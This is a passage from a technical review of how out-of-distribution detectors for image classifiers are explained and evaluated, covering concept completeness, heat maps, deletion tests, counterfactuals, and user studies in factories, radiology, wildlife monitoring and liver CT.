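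## Measured quality of explanations

A set of concepts can explain a classifier's labels well but explain its out-of-distribution detector poorly. Choi and colleagues showed this by measuring how well a detector works when it receives only concept scores. Other researchers have measured how closely heat maps match human-marked defects, how removing the highlighted pixels changes the detector's score, and whether the detector accepts an altered version of an image it had flagged. These measures allow comparisons that single examples cannot support, but each covers only one aspect of an explanation.

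### Running a detector on concepts

Choi and colleagues cut the classifier at a late layer, whose output is a grid with one list of features for each patch of the image. A concept is a direction in this feature space, given by a vector of length 1. The detector then runs on concepts as follows:

1. For each patch and each concept, the method computes a concept score, which is the inner product of the patch's features and the concept vector.
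2. A small neural network, g, reconstructs the original features from the concept scores alone.
3. The remaining layers of the classifier process the reconstructed features.
4. The detector computes its score from these layers in the usual way.

If the detector works as well as before, the concepts have kept the information it needs. Detection completeness expresses this as the share of the AUROC above chance that survives:

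completeness = (AUROC with reconstructed features − 50%) / (AUROC with original features − 50%)

The numerator uses the g that gives the highest AUROC. For example, if the AUROC falls from 90% to 80%, completeness is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.75, because the chance level is 50%. Classification completeness is the same ratio for the classifier's accuracy, where the chance level is one divided by the number of classes.

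A second measure, concept separability, compares the images that the detector accepts with those it flags. It reduces each concept to its strongest response anywhere in the image, so that every image has one short list of numbers. If μ_in and μ_out are the average lists of the accepted and flagged images, and the matrix S_w collects the spread within the two groups, then

separability = (μ_out − μ_in)ᵀ S_w⁻¹ (μ_out − μ_in)

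For a single concept, the measure is the squared difference between the average concept scores of accepted and flagged images, divided by the sum of squared deviations within the two groups. A high value means that a person comparing the two groups' scores should see a clear difference.

#### Learning concepts for the detector

An earlier method, published by Yeh and colleagues in 2020, learns concepts for the classifier alone. It looks for concept vectors and a network g that keep the predicted labels correct, and it rewards concepts that are coherent and do not duplicate each other. Choi and colleagues add three terms to this objective:

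- a penalty for the squared distance between the original and the reconstructed features
- a penalty for the squared difference between the detector's original score and its score on the reconstructed features
- a reward for separability

The penalty on the detector's score needs OOD images as well as ID images. Choi and colleagues used 30,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a general collection, and excluded pictures of the fifty animal classes in their ID dataset, Animals with Attributes. They learned 100 concepts for each of five detectors and measured completeness on other OOD collections, including scenes and textures:

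| Detector | Scenes, concepts for the classifier only | Scenes, concepts for both | Textures, concepts for the classifier only | Textures, concepts for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.774 | 0.960 | 0.593 | 0.937 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.973 | 0.618 | 0.945 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.971 | 0.605 | 0.951 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.943 | 0.557 | 0.936 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.961 | 0.591 | 0.949 |

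The concepts learned for the classifier alone had a classification completeness of at least 0.977, so they preserved almost all of the classifier's accuracy. However, they lost 23% to 33% of the detectors' AUROC above chance on scenes and 38% to 44% on textures. Choi and colleagues attribute this loss to distorted features. A distortion may leave the top class unchanged but still shift the score a detector computes from the same features.

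Separability also improved, but the scale used to measure it is unclear. Choi and colleagues report it as a relative gain over the classifier's own concepts, with a median of 2.76 for the softmax baseline on scenes. By that definition, the classifier's own concepts should have a gain of zero, but they are listed at 0.69.

Giving separability a large weight made the concepts less coherent. Choi and colleagues warn that users could hardly tell what such concepts stand for. For the energy detector, adding the separability reward to the two penalties also lowered completeness on scenes from 0.965 to 0.943.

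A concept version with high completeness can still make different decisions from the original detector, because two detectors can have the same AUROC and flag different images. The share of images on which both versions agree would measure this more directly. Completeness also covers all the learned concepts together, with a separate score for every patch, whereas the published explanations show a bar chart of five concepts.

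#### Ranking concepts by Shapley value

Choi and colleagues choose which concepts to show using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A concept's Shapley value is the average gain in completeness from adding it, taken over every order in which the concepts could be added. They compute completeness separately for each predicted class, so the ranking for "collie" can differ from the ranking for "horse".

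Suppose there are only two concepts, with a completeness of 0.5 for "fur" alone, 0.3 for "face" alone and 0.9 for both. "Fur" adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.6 if second, so its Shapley value is 0.55. The Shapley value of "face" is 0.35, and the two add up to 0.9. With 100 concepts there are about 10^30 subsets, so in practice the values have to be estimated.

For pictures labelled "collie", the most important concepts for the energy detector were "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". The detector accepted one OOD picture with this label, whose fur score was as high as that of ordinary collies. Choi and colleagues consider the miss understandable because the picture did contain fur. Classifier-only concepts were more generic and hardly differed between accepted and flagged pictures.

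### Heat maps that add up to the detector score

A detector can also produce its own heat map. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, built such a detector, FCDD, for anomaly detection, where the normal images often belong to a single class. The network has only convolutional and pooling layers, so each number φ in its output grid depends on a limited region of the image. FCDD converts each of these numbers into a heat value:

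a = √(φ² + 1) − 1

The detector score is the sum of the heat values. Training minimises their average, ā, for normal images and minimises −ln(1 − exp(−ā)) for examples of anomalies. An anomalous image with an average of 0.1 adds 2.35 to the loss, and one with an average of 3 adds only 0.05, so training raises the heat values of anomalies.

The values in an FCDD heat map together account for the whole score, unlike the STOOD-X heat maps, which trace the predicted class. For example, if the values are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.6, the last one supplies 90% of the score. The FCDD map is less exact about position, because each value summarises a whole region. To draw the map at full size, FCDD spreads each value over its region with a Gaussian blur.

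#### The score against marked defects

Liznerski and colleagues tested the maps on MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of products and surfaces in which people have outlined the defects. They measured pixel-level AUROC, the probability that a random defective pixel has a higher value on the map than a random intact one. FCDD averaged 92%, compared with 89% for the best earlier methods, when it was trained on normal pictures and copies with coloured blobs added. Adding three to eight images of real, outlined defects per product to the training data raised the average to 96%.

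The pixel-level AUROC depends on how the heat map is produced. Changing the width of the blur moved it between 86% and 92%, and a user without images of outlined defects could not tell which width is best. Enlarging the image region used to compute each heat value from 53 to 243 pixels across lowered the pixel-level AUROC from 88% to 75%. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, detection AUROC fell only from 93.3% to 92.4%, so a detector can perform well even if its heat map is poor.

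Bertoldo and Decencière (2022) tested the reproducibility of FCDD by rerunning the experiments with the original code, and came within 2 percentage points of every published result on MVTec-AD. They also compared the methods product by product with a rank test, and concluded that the claim that FCDD exceeds the state of the art should be treated with caution. FCDD had the best average, but on pills, for example, it scored 81% while an earlier method scored 93%.

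A heat map can be faithful to the detector without matching the outlined defects. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC have a watermark in the lower left corner. When Liznerski and colleagues trained FCDD to treat horses as anomalies, some of its heat maps marked the watermark instead of the horse. Such a map would score poorly against an outline of the horse, although it correctly shows what the detector used. Bertoldo and Decencière found similar maps when they repeated the experiment.

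The measure also applies only to anomalies that can be outlined, such as a scratch on a screw. If the whole picture shows an unfamiliar animal, no particular region is the defect.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test compares a heat map with the model's behaviour instead of with human annotations. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes a version for classifiers in which a program removes pixels, from most to least important, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, and a small area means that the highlighted pixels mattered to the prediction.

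In an invented example, the program removes a quarter of the pixels at a time from an image with a class probability of 90%:

| Heat map | 0% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| B | 90% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 55% |

Map A is better because the probability falls as soon as its most important pixels are removed. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that inserting the k most important pixels is the same as removing all the others.

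#### What replaces the removed pixels

A deletion test has to replace the pixels it removes, for example with black, noise or a local average. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) applied deletion tests to more than 15 heat-map methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The ranking of the methods depended strongly on the replacement.

They proved that the same problem arises for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. Suppose two pixels have weights 3 and 1 and values 1 and 5. Replacing each with zero changes the output by 3 and 5 respectively, so the second pixel matters more. Adding 0.5 to each as noise changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5, so the first pixel matters more. Both rankings are correct, because the first measures the effect of removing a pixel's value and the second measures the effect of adding noise to it.

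A deletion test on a flagged image would check whether the detector score falls when the strange part is removed. But covering that part with a grey patch also makes the image unusual, so the score may rise instead. Picard and colleagues measured this side effect using the distance to the nearest training image in feature space. None of the existing pixel replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the image close to the ID images. Insertion gave more stable rankings, but 80% of its score came from steps at which the image was still far OOD.

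The proposed replacement image is designed to produce zero features in the layer before the logits, and it improved the trade-off. A detector that uses earlier layers may still score such an image as unusual.

#### Newer measures

One safeguard is to compare the highlighted region with other regions. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) does this for models that outline objects. It deletes the pixels the heatmap ranks highest inside the object and, separately, those it ranks highest outside, then divides the outside effect by the inside effect. If deleting the inside pixels lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.2 (75%) and deleting the outside pixels lowers it from 0.8 to 0.68 (15%), the ratio is 0.2. A low ratio means the model depends mainly on the object. A similar comparison for an out-of-distribution flag could show whether a grey patch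 of the same size placed anywhere else would change the detector score as much.

Detection strength can also distort comparisons between groups of images. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) tested explanations for a system that finds pedestrians in road scenes. The deletion result rose with the strength of the detection, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.82, so a weak detection tends to get a poor result whatever the quality of its heat map. After the researchers controlled for detection strength, faithfulness still differed between two collections of driving videos. A heat-map method that does well on ID images may therefore do worse on images from another source.

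### Explanations with a proof

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace the deletion test with a proof. Their system, VeriX+, finds a set of pixels sufficient for the predicted class. If these pixels stay the same, changing the others by up to a fixed amount, such as 5% of the brightness range, cannot alter the label. The set is also minimal, meaning that removing any one pixel from it would break the guarantee.

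The number of pixels needed to secure an image's label was a useful detector score. Wu and colleagues gave a digit classifier 300 greyscale images of the same size from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign collection. The OOD images needed more pixels than the MNIST images. The AUROC was 93% for CIFAR-10 and 98% for traffic signs, both higher than with the top softmax probability.

The guarantee applies only to the predicted label, so the explanation identifies the pixels that secure the prediction "3" but not the pixels that got the image flagged as unlike a digit. The proofs are also slow, averaging 42 seconds per image for the small digit network and about six minutes for a CIFAR-10 network.

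### Counterfactual distance as a detector score

Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, detect OOD images by how far their features have to change before the classifier gives them a different label. They build on earlier evidence that such images tend to lie closer to the boundaries between classes. For an image with feature vector z, the score is

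score = the average over all other classes y of ‖c_y − z‖ / ‖z − μ‖

where c_y is a counterfactual feature vector for class y and μ is the average feature vector of the training images. In this method a low score means an unusual image. With distances of 2 and 4 to the counterfactuals of two other classes and a distance of 10 to the average, the score is (0.2 + 0.4)/2, or 0.3.

Stoica and colleagues tried two ways to find c_y. The simpler one, NNCE, takes the nearest training image of class y. The other, NICE, starts from z and copies features from that training image until the label changes, which usually gives a closer counterfactual. The average AUROC over four OOD collections was:

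| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual distance, NICE | 93.5% | 95.3% | not tested |
| Counterfactual distance, NNCE | 91.3% | 97.1% | 92.6% |
| fDBD (approximate distance to the boundaries) | 93.2% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.1% | 82.9% | 89.1% |
| ViM | 93.4% | 81.7% | 87.1% |

(The published CIFAR-10 average for nearest neighbours is 89.2%, but the four results behind it average 93.1%.)

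On CIFAR-10, the method matches its rivals in AUROC but has a slightly worse FPR95, at 25.8% compared with 23.8% for fDBD. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 is 13.8%, compared with 50.5% for the best rival. The AUROC comparison is safer because Stoica and colleagues ran the rivals with OpenOOD's code, which defines FPR95 the other way round.

The lead on CIFAR-100 is so large that it needs independent replication. On house numbers, the method reached 99.99%, while no rival exceeded 84.5%. Stoica and colleagues suggest that distances to more classes make the score more accurate. But using only the 25 most likely classes still gave an average of 96.9%, so most of the lead does not require all 100.

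The method's lead on ImageNet-200 comes mainly from one collection, OpenImage-O, where its AUROC was 99.6% and the best rival's was 91.7%. Across the other three collections, the method averaged 90.2% and fDBD 89.7%, but fDBD had the better FPR95. On SSB-hard, the only near-OOD collection in these tests, the method scored 80.6% and the softmax baseline 80.3%.

#### An 8 that the network labelled "3"

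The method can show the training images it used to compute its distances, with almost no extra computation. Stoica and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and tested it on an 8, which the network labelled "3". The explanation showed the nearest threes and the nearest images from the other classes. The 8 looked unlike the threes, and in feature space it was closer to the twos. Stoica and colleagues conclude that a user can see that the digit belongs to no known class.

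In another case, the network labelled an oddly written 5 as "0". The nearest images from other classes were fives that clearly resembled the input, so a user could recover the right label. In both cases the nearest class differed from the predicted one, so the user must judge from the resemblance whether the input is an unfamiliar digit or a badly written familiar one.

The explanation also includes images of the predicted class, which the score formula leaves out, so the row of threes played no part in the detector score. The score is low when other classes are relatively close, so a user would be wrong to read a flag as "unlike anything in the training data". With the NNCE search, a feature vector extremely far from all training images would have a score near 1, because its distances to any training image and to the average would be almost equal. CIFAR-10's own test images averaged 0.32,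 so the detector would accept such an input as ID.

### Normal versions of anomalous images

*Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) defines a counterfactual by its detector score instead of its label. The counterfactual is a slightly changed version of the flagged image with an anomaly score close to zero. A generator network produces two or more counterfactuals for each image, and is trained to make them realistic, close to the original, clearly different from each other and matched to the requested anomaly score.

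In one experiment, the normal images were red digits and 1s of any colour. For a green 7, one counterfactual removed the horizontal bar, leaving a green 1, and another turned the 7 red. Either change was enough to make the image normal. An FCDD heat map marked the bar but could not show that the colour was also wrong, because colour has no separate location.

*Reimagining Anomalies* measures the quality of these pictures in several ways. For the detector trained to separate normal images from a general collection of outliers, with one class as normal, the results were:

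| Measure | Ideal value | MNIST | Coloured MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC between normal images and counterfactuals | 50% | 72.0% | 55.6% | 47.5% |
| AUROC of a detector retrained on counterfactuals | As with normal images | 91.3% | 80.6% | 59.0% |
| AUROC of a detector trained on normal images | (for comparison) | 97.7% | 97.1% | 96.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector gave the counterfactuals scores similar to those of normal images, but a detector trained on the counterfactuals instead of real normal images performed only slightly better than chance. Many of the counterfactuals probably got low anomaly scores without showing what normal images look like. A low anomaly score is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation, because a generator trained against a detector can learn to exploit the detector's weaknesses.

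The researchers also trained a classifier to tell the versions apart, and it was right for 93% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. The classifier was part of the generator's training, so its accuracy does not show that a person would notice the same differences. On CIFAR-10, the versions often differed mainly in the background.

The method revealed a fault in a detector trained with only blue digits as examples of anomalies. This training had lowered the detector's AUROC from 98% to 75%. Counterfactuals for blue digits looked roughly normal, but those for yellow and cyan digits did not, which suggested that the detector had learned to treat blue as anomalous instead of learning what normal digits look like.

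### A different class is not an accepted image

A counterfactual that only changes the predicted class does not generally explain why an image was flagged as OOD, because the image can change from "3" to "2" and remain OOD. In the method of Stoica and colleagues, the class changes explain part of the score, since the score is an average of their distances. These changes show that the image lies near several class boundaries, but not what would have to change for the detector to accept it.

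A simple check is to run the detector on the counterfactual. If the detector still flags it, the change did not address the reason for the flag. Passing this check is not enough. A training image of a 2 would normally pass, but it may differ from a flagged 8 in dozens of ways, and the user would not know which mattered. A useful counterfactual has to be acceptable to the detector, close to the original and recognisable to a person. *Reimagining Anomalies* aims for all three, but measures recognisability only with automated metrics.

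### The choice of OOD images and the human reader

Completeness depends on the OOD images in the test. For the softmax baseline, with the same concepts and detector, completeness was 0.774 on scenes and 0.593 on textures. The ratio also becomes unstable when a detector is close to chance, so it is least reliable for the hardest OOD images. For example, if the AUROC falls from 52% to 51%, completeness is 0.5, although detection has barely changed. Choi and colleagues tested on scenes and textures but not on near-OOD images such as unfamiliar animals, so their results do not show how complete the concepts are for those images.

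The OOD images used for learning mattered less in the one case Choi and colleagues tested. When they replaced the MSCOCO photographs with altered versions of the animal pictures, completeness for the energy detector fell only from 0.943 to 0.940 on scenes. A user without a suitable OOD collection may therefore still be able to learn concepts for a detector.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) analyses why concepts can fail on OOD images. A fixed set of concepts can reconstruct only features that lie in certain directions, and OOD features may vary in others. The analysis divides the reconstruction error into an unavoidable part, which would remain even with the best set of the same number of concepts, and an avoidable part, which is due to the chosen concepts. The avoidable part is controlled by the "faithfulness gap",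 the distance between the directions that the concepts cover and the best directions for the OOD features. Finding those best directions requires OOD data.

None of these measures tests whether people understand why an image was flagged. Separability shows that the concept scores of accepted and flagged images differ, but a user may still not know what the concepts mean. Choi and colleagues call a study with people the ultimate test, but explain that it would be hard to design. People can often judge an explanation of why an animal was classified as a collie by comparing it with the features they expect a collie to have. To judge an explanation of why an image was flagged, they need a sense of the whole range of normal images, which a few examples may not convey. Stoica and colleagues also acknowledge that their case studies do not measure how useful the explanations are in practice, and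 they plan studies with users.

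## Studies with people and reports from use

Researchers have often tested whether explanations help people, but they have hardly ever tested explanations of an OOD flag. A literature search in late 2026 found no experiment in which people saw why a detector had flagged an image as unfamiliar to a classifier. In the closest experiment, factory workers who saw heat maps from an anomaly detector made far fewer mistakes than colleagues without the maps. In most other experiments, people judge whether a classifier's label is right. Explanations made people more willing to accept wrong labels in several of these experiments. This is a concern for flagged images, because any label the classifier gives to an image of an unfamiliar class is wrong.

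### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Each worker had 35 minutes to judge 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. The detector was trained only on pictures of faultless boards and scored each new board from 0 to 100 by comparing it with them. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. All workers saw the score and a reference picture of a faultless board. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of the regions that differed most from faultless boards.

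Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faultless boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected, was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heat map. Converted into boards per worker, the average results were:

| Who decided | Faultless boards rejected, out of 172 | Defective boards approved, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with the score | About 8 | About 5 |
| Workers with the score and the heat map | Fewer than 1 | About 2 |
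| The detector alone | 3 | 2 |

Workers who saw only the score would have done better by always following it. Those who also saw the heat map missed no more defects than the detector did and rejected fewer good boards. Both groups took about five seconds per picture. Senoner and colleagues also report that workers with the heat map overruled 96.9% of the detector's mistakes, compared with 86.4% for the others. But the detector made only five mistakes on these pictures, so this result is weak evidence of how workers would handle other mistakes.

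Because the heat map was assigned at random, the difference between the groups is good evidence that it helped. But the task was easier than judging most OOD flags, because a missing component has a definite location and the workers could compare each board with a picture of what it should look like. A classifier with a thousand classes has no single reference picture of this kind. A group of non-experts recruited online also gained 6.3 percentage points from the heat maps, so long experience was not essential.

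Senoner and colleagues ran a second experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Here the score came from an ordinary classifier. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. The whole gain came from fewer false alarms, since the groups with and without heat maps both found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions. Radiologists with heat maps followed more of the classifier's correct scores (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). Agreeing more often with a classifier improves accuracy when it is usually right, as it was here, but not on images of classes it has never seen.

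### Dog breeds the classifier had never seen

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that included OOD images. The 54 participants were recruited through a university mailing list, and most had some experience with machine learning. They played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's labels and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how ready the classifier was for sale. In one of five conditions, the dogs belonged to breeds missing from the training data.

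Participants did not recommend the classifier in that condition, and they cited its wrong labels, not its heat maps, as the reason. Ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of heat map. Since everyone saw heat maps, the experiment cannot show whether people would have done worse without them. It also included no detector, and participants judged the classifier as a whole instead of deciding what to do with a single image.

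In another condition, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps help when the labels do not reveal a problem. They trained a classifier on pictures in which every breed had its own background, such as a canyon for all beagles, and tested it on pictures with the same backgrounds. Most participants said the heat maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the classifier. With one kind of heat map, integrated gradients, this classifier got a slightly higher average rating (3.1) than a sound one (2.8). STOOD-X relies on users to report such shortcuts, as with the stones in the picture of the supposed fox, but these results suggest that while many users would notice a shortcut, some would not act on it.

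Heat maps of OOD images may also look ordinary. Adebayo and colleagues computed heat maps of the same clothing pictures for two networks, one trained on clothing and one on ImageNet. With several methods, the two maps looked alike, so a person judging by eye could easily miss that their pixel rankings were almost unrelated.

People also need to know which classes the classifier has learned. Participants in the dog experiment received a guide to the ten breeds. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave participants no such list, and one complained that it was hard to judge a label without knowing whether the model had been trained on that class. The main question for someone reviewing an OOD flag is whether the model was trained on the class in the image.

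### Similar training images as evidence

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, compared the nearest training images with heat maps as aids for judging labels. Their 320 lay participants saw a picture, the classifier's label and its confidence, and answered whether the label was right. Each participant worked with one kind of explanation or with none:

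| Explanation | Correct answers, ImageNet | Correct answers, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heat map (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images of the predicted class | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a person who always answered "no" would have scored about 67%. The best group on ImageNet scored nine percentage points higher than that, while every group scored lower on dog breeds.

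The map of the most noticeable object was made without any information about the classifier, yet it helped people about as much as GradCAM did. GradCAM may therefore have shown people little beyond where the object was. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), with 240 participants per dataset, people studied five examples and then predicted the classifier's output on seven new images. Those who had seen maps made without information about the classifier did worse than those who had seen no explanation.

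The neighbours did poorly on dogs because the researchers had altered a third of the pictures to mislead the classifier. On unaltered dogs, weighted by how often easy and hard cases occur, people shown neighbours did best, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a simple rule that accepts a label when the classifier's confidence is high enough. On altered dogs, all the explanations tended to make people agree with the wrong label. The neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and lay participants could not tell the two apart, a difficulty that near-OOD images also pose.

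In a smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers, accuracy was also higher with neighbours (76.7%) than with GradCAM (68.0%). Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether computed measures predict how useful a heat map is to people. They used three measures of how well a heat map matches a box that people had drawn around the object, and the correlations with participants' accuracy were between −0.12 and 0.22. A high score on such a measure is therefore weak evidence that a heat map will help people.

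#### Marking the parts that match

To narrow down what two pictures have in common, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built classifiers that compare images part by part. The explanation shows five training images and marks five pairs of matching parts, such as the beaks of two birds. The experiment had 709 participants, with about 60 for each explanation and dataset, and half of the labels were right. For bird species, the results were:

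| Explanation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Nearest training images | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| Training images with matching parts marked | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

Plain neighbours made people more trusting. They are chosen to resemble the picture whether or not the label is right, so people accepted two thirds of the wrong labels. Marked parts made people more critical, but also led them to reject a few more right labels.

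Each group judged a different classifier on different pictures, which may explain part of these differences. A cleaner comparison comes from another group, which saw the same kind of training images as the third group but without the marks, and gave 65.7% correct answers. The marks therefore added about four percentage points. They made no significant difference on ImageNet, where people without any explanation did best (81.6%, against 75.8% to 78.9% for the others). Most ImageNet classes are everyday things that people recognise unaided.

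This is mildly encouraging for STOOD-X, because its explanation also marks regions in the picture and in its neighbours. But Sevillano-García and colleagues present the explanation as a way to foster trust, and in the bird experiment the most trusting group caught the fewest errors. The participants also judged only ordinary photographs of known species. The paper's results on sketches and altered pictures concern only the accuracy of the classifiers.

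### Wildlife pictures the classifier passed on

A flag may help even without a reason. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. A classifier decides whether a picture contains an animal and defers to a person if its score falls in an uncertain middle range. In the experiment, 198 participants each judged 80 deferred pictures. The accompanying message varied from picture to picture. It could mention that the classifier had deferred, give the classifier's guess, do both or do neither. The share of correct answers was:

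| Message | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the deferral | 58.4% | About 56.5% |
| The classifier deferred | 61.9% | About 59% |

(The figures in the right-hand column follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.)

Participants did better when they knew that the classifier had deferred, perhaps because they expected a hard picture and looked more carefully. Seeing the classifier's guess made them less accurate. When the guess was wrong and came without a warning, only 41.9% of answers were correct, below the 50% expected by chance. Correct guesses helped less than wrong ones hurt, because people and the classifier tended to find the same pictures difficult, and on those pictures people were unsure and easier to sway.

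This suggests a risk for explanations built around the predicted class. A heat map for "fox" or a row of fox pictures shows the user the classifier's guess, which is wrong on an OOD image. Nobody has tested whether the explanation offsets the influence of that guess. The experiment also differs from OOD detection, because its classifier would not have deferred on an unfamiliar image that it labelled with confidence.

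#### The estimated saving in working time

Bondi and colleagues also estimated the workload for a project that collects about 109,000 pictures a month. If the classifier defers on 1% of them, people have to check about 1,000. The researchers estimated that this would take at most 3 hours, compared with 302 hours for checking every picture. They calculated the 302 hours at ten seconds per picture, although they allow only one second for an easy one. If only the deferred pictures take ten seconds and the rest take one, checking everything would take about 33 hours, and deferral would save about 30 hours a month instead of 300.

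On past data, the classifier was wrong about 2.2% of the pictures it did not defer. At that rate, roughly 2,400 wrong answers a month would go unreviewed. All of these numbers are projections from stored pictures, so they do not measure how the system would perform with new cameras or in another season.

### Tests on stored clinical images

Reports from live use can show how many flags people have to check and how the images change over time. They rarely include a comparison group, so they cannot easily show that a detector or an explanation improved decisions. A search for such reports in medical imaging found only retrospective tests, in which researchers run a detector on stored images and no one acts on its flags. The audit of pedestrian detection described earlier also used recorded driving videos.

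Some images that reach a medical classifier by mistake are obviously wrong. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that photographs of the outside of the eye, and even chest X-rays, can end up in a system meant for retinal images, and suggests that they may be fairly easy to detect. A clinician who opens one will also immediately see the problem, so an explanation would add little.

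In *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025) used a detector based on a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to find side views among frontal chest X-rays. It classified 97.5% of the images correctly and raised no false alarms, so all its errors were missed side views.

Smaller unfamiliar details are harder to detect. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested detectors for a skin-lesion classifier on 8,964 pictures that included a colour chart, which none of the training pictures did. Detection depended on the chart's colour and was worst for black charts. The researchers also recoloured charts to rule out other differences between the pictures as the cause. A clinic could therefore find that its detector works well on one supplier's charts and poorly on another's. The test does not show how well the detectors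 would recognise an unfamiliar skin disease.

#### Failed outlines of the liver

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, came closer to clinical practice. They studied a model that a cancer centre had already deployed to outline the liver in CT scans. Three readers judged its outlines on 400 of the centre's own scans and 100 from outside, and counted an outline as a failure if it needed major editing. The researchers then checked which failures six detectors would have flagged. The best one uses five versions of the model, each trained on a different part of the data, and flags a scan if their outlines disagree by more than a small tolerance. Three of the detectors compare as follows:

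| Detector | Failures caught, own scans (13) | False alarms, own scans (387) | Failures caught, outside scans (5) | False alarms, outside scans (95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between outlines | 13 | About 46 | 5 | About 22 |
| Softmax baseline | 7 | About 77 | 2 | About 46 |
| Energy | 4 | About 58 | 0 | About 38 |

Even with the best detector, nearly four out of five flags on the centre's own scans would have been false alarms. That may be acceptable, since a reader would need to check only 59 of the 400 scans to find all 13 failures. With the same threshold, the false-alarm rate rose from 12% on the centre's own scans to 23% on outside scans. Bennett and colleagues do not report how long a check takes, so the working time required is unknown.

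The reported 95% confidence interval for the share of failures caught is 100% to 100%, but this is an artefact of the method, which repeatedly redraws scans from the same sample. Because that sample contains no missed failures, the redrawn samples can't contain any either. By an exact calculation, catching 13 out of 13 failures is compatible with a true rate as low as about 75%.

The thresholds came from another 400 scans, on which a radiologist had found 52 failures. Unlike a conformal test, this method needs examples of failures to set its threshold, and these become rarer as the model improves. Bennett and colleagues warn that a hospital may have to collect new examples whenever it updates the model. Gradual changes in the scans raise a similar problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues,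 2024) proposes monitoring them with a manufacturing technique that tracks a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it leaves its usual range. Several of the researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

Bennett and colleagues consider explanations crucial and show heat maps of uncertainty for one scan with many metastases. The maps highlight areas that the model had wrongly left out of the liver. However, the maps come from two of the weaker detectors, so they do not explain the best detector's flags. The readers also did not use the maps for any decisions.
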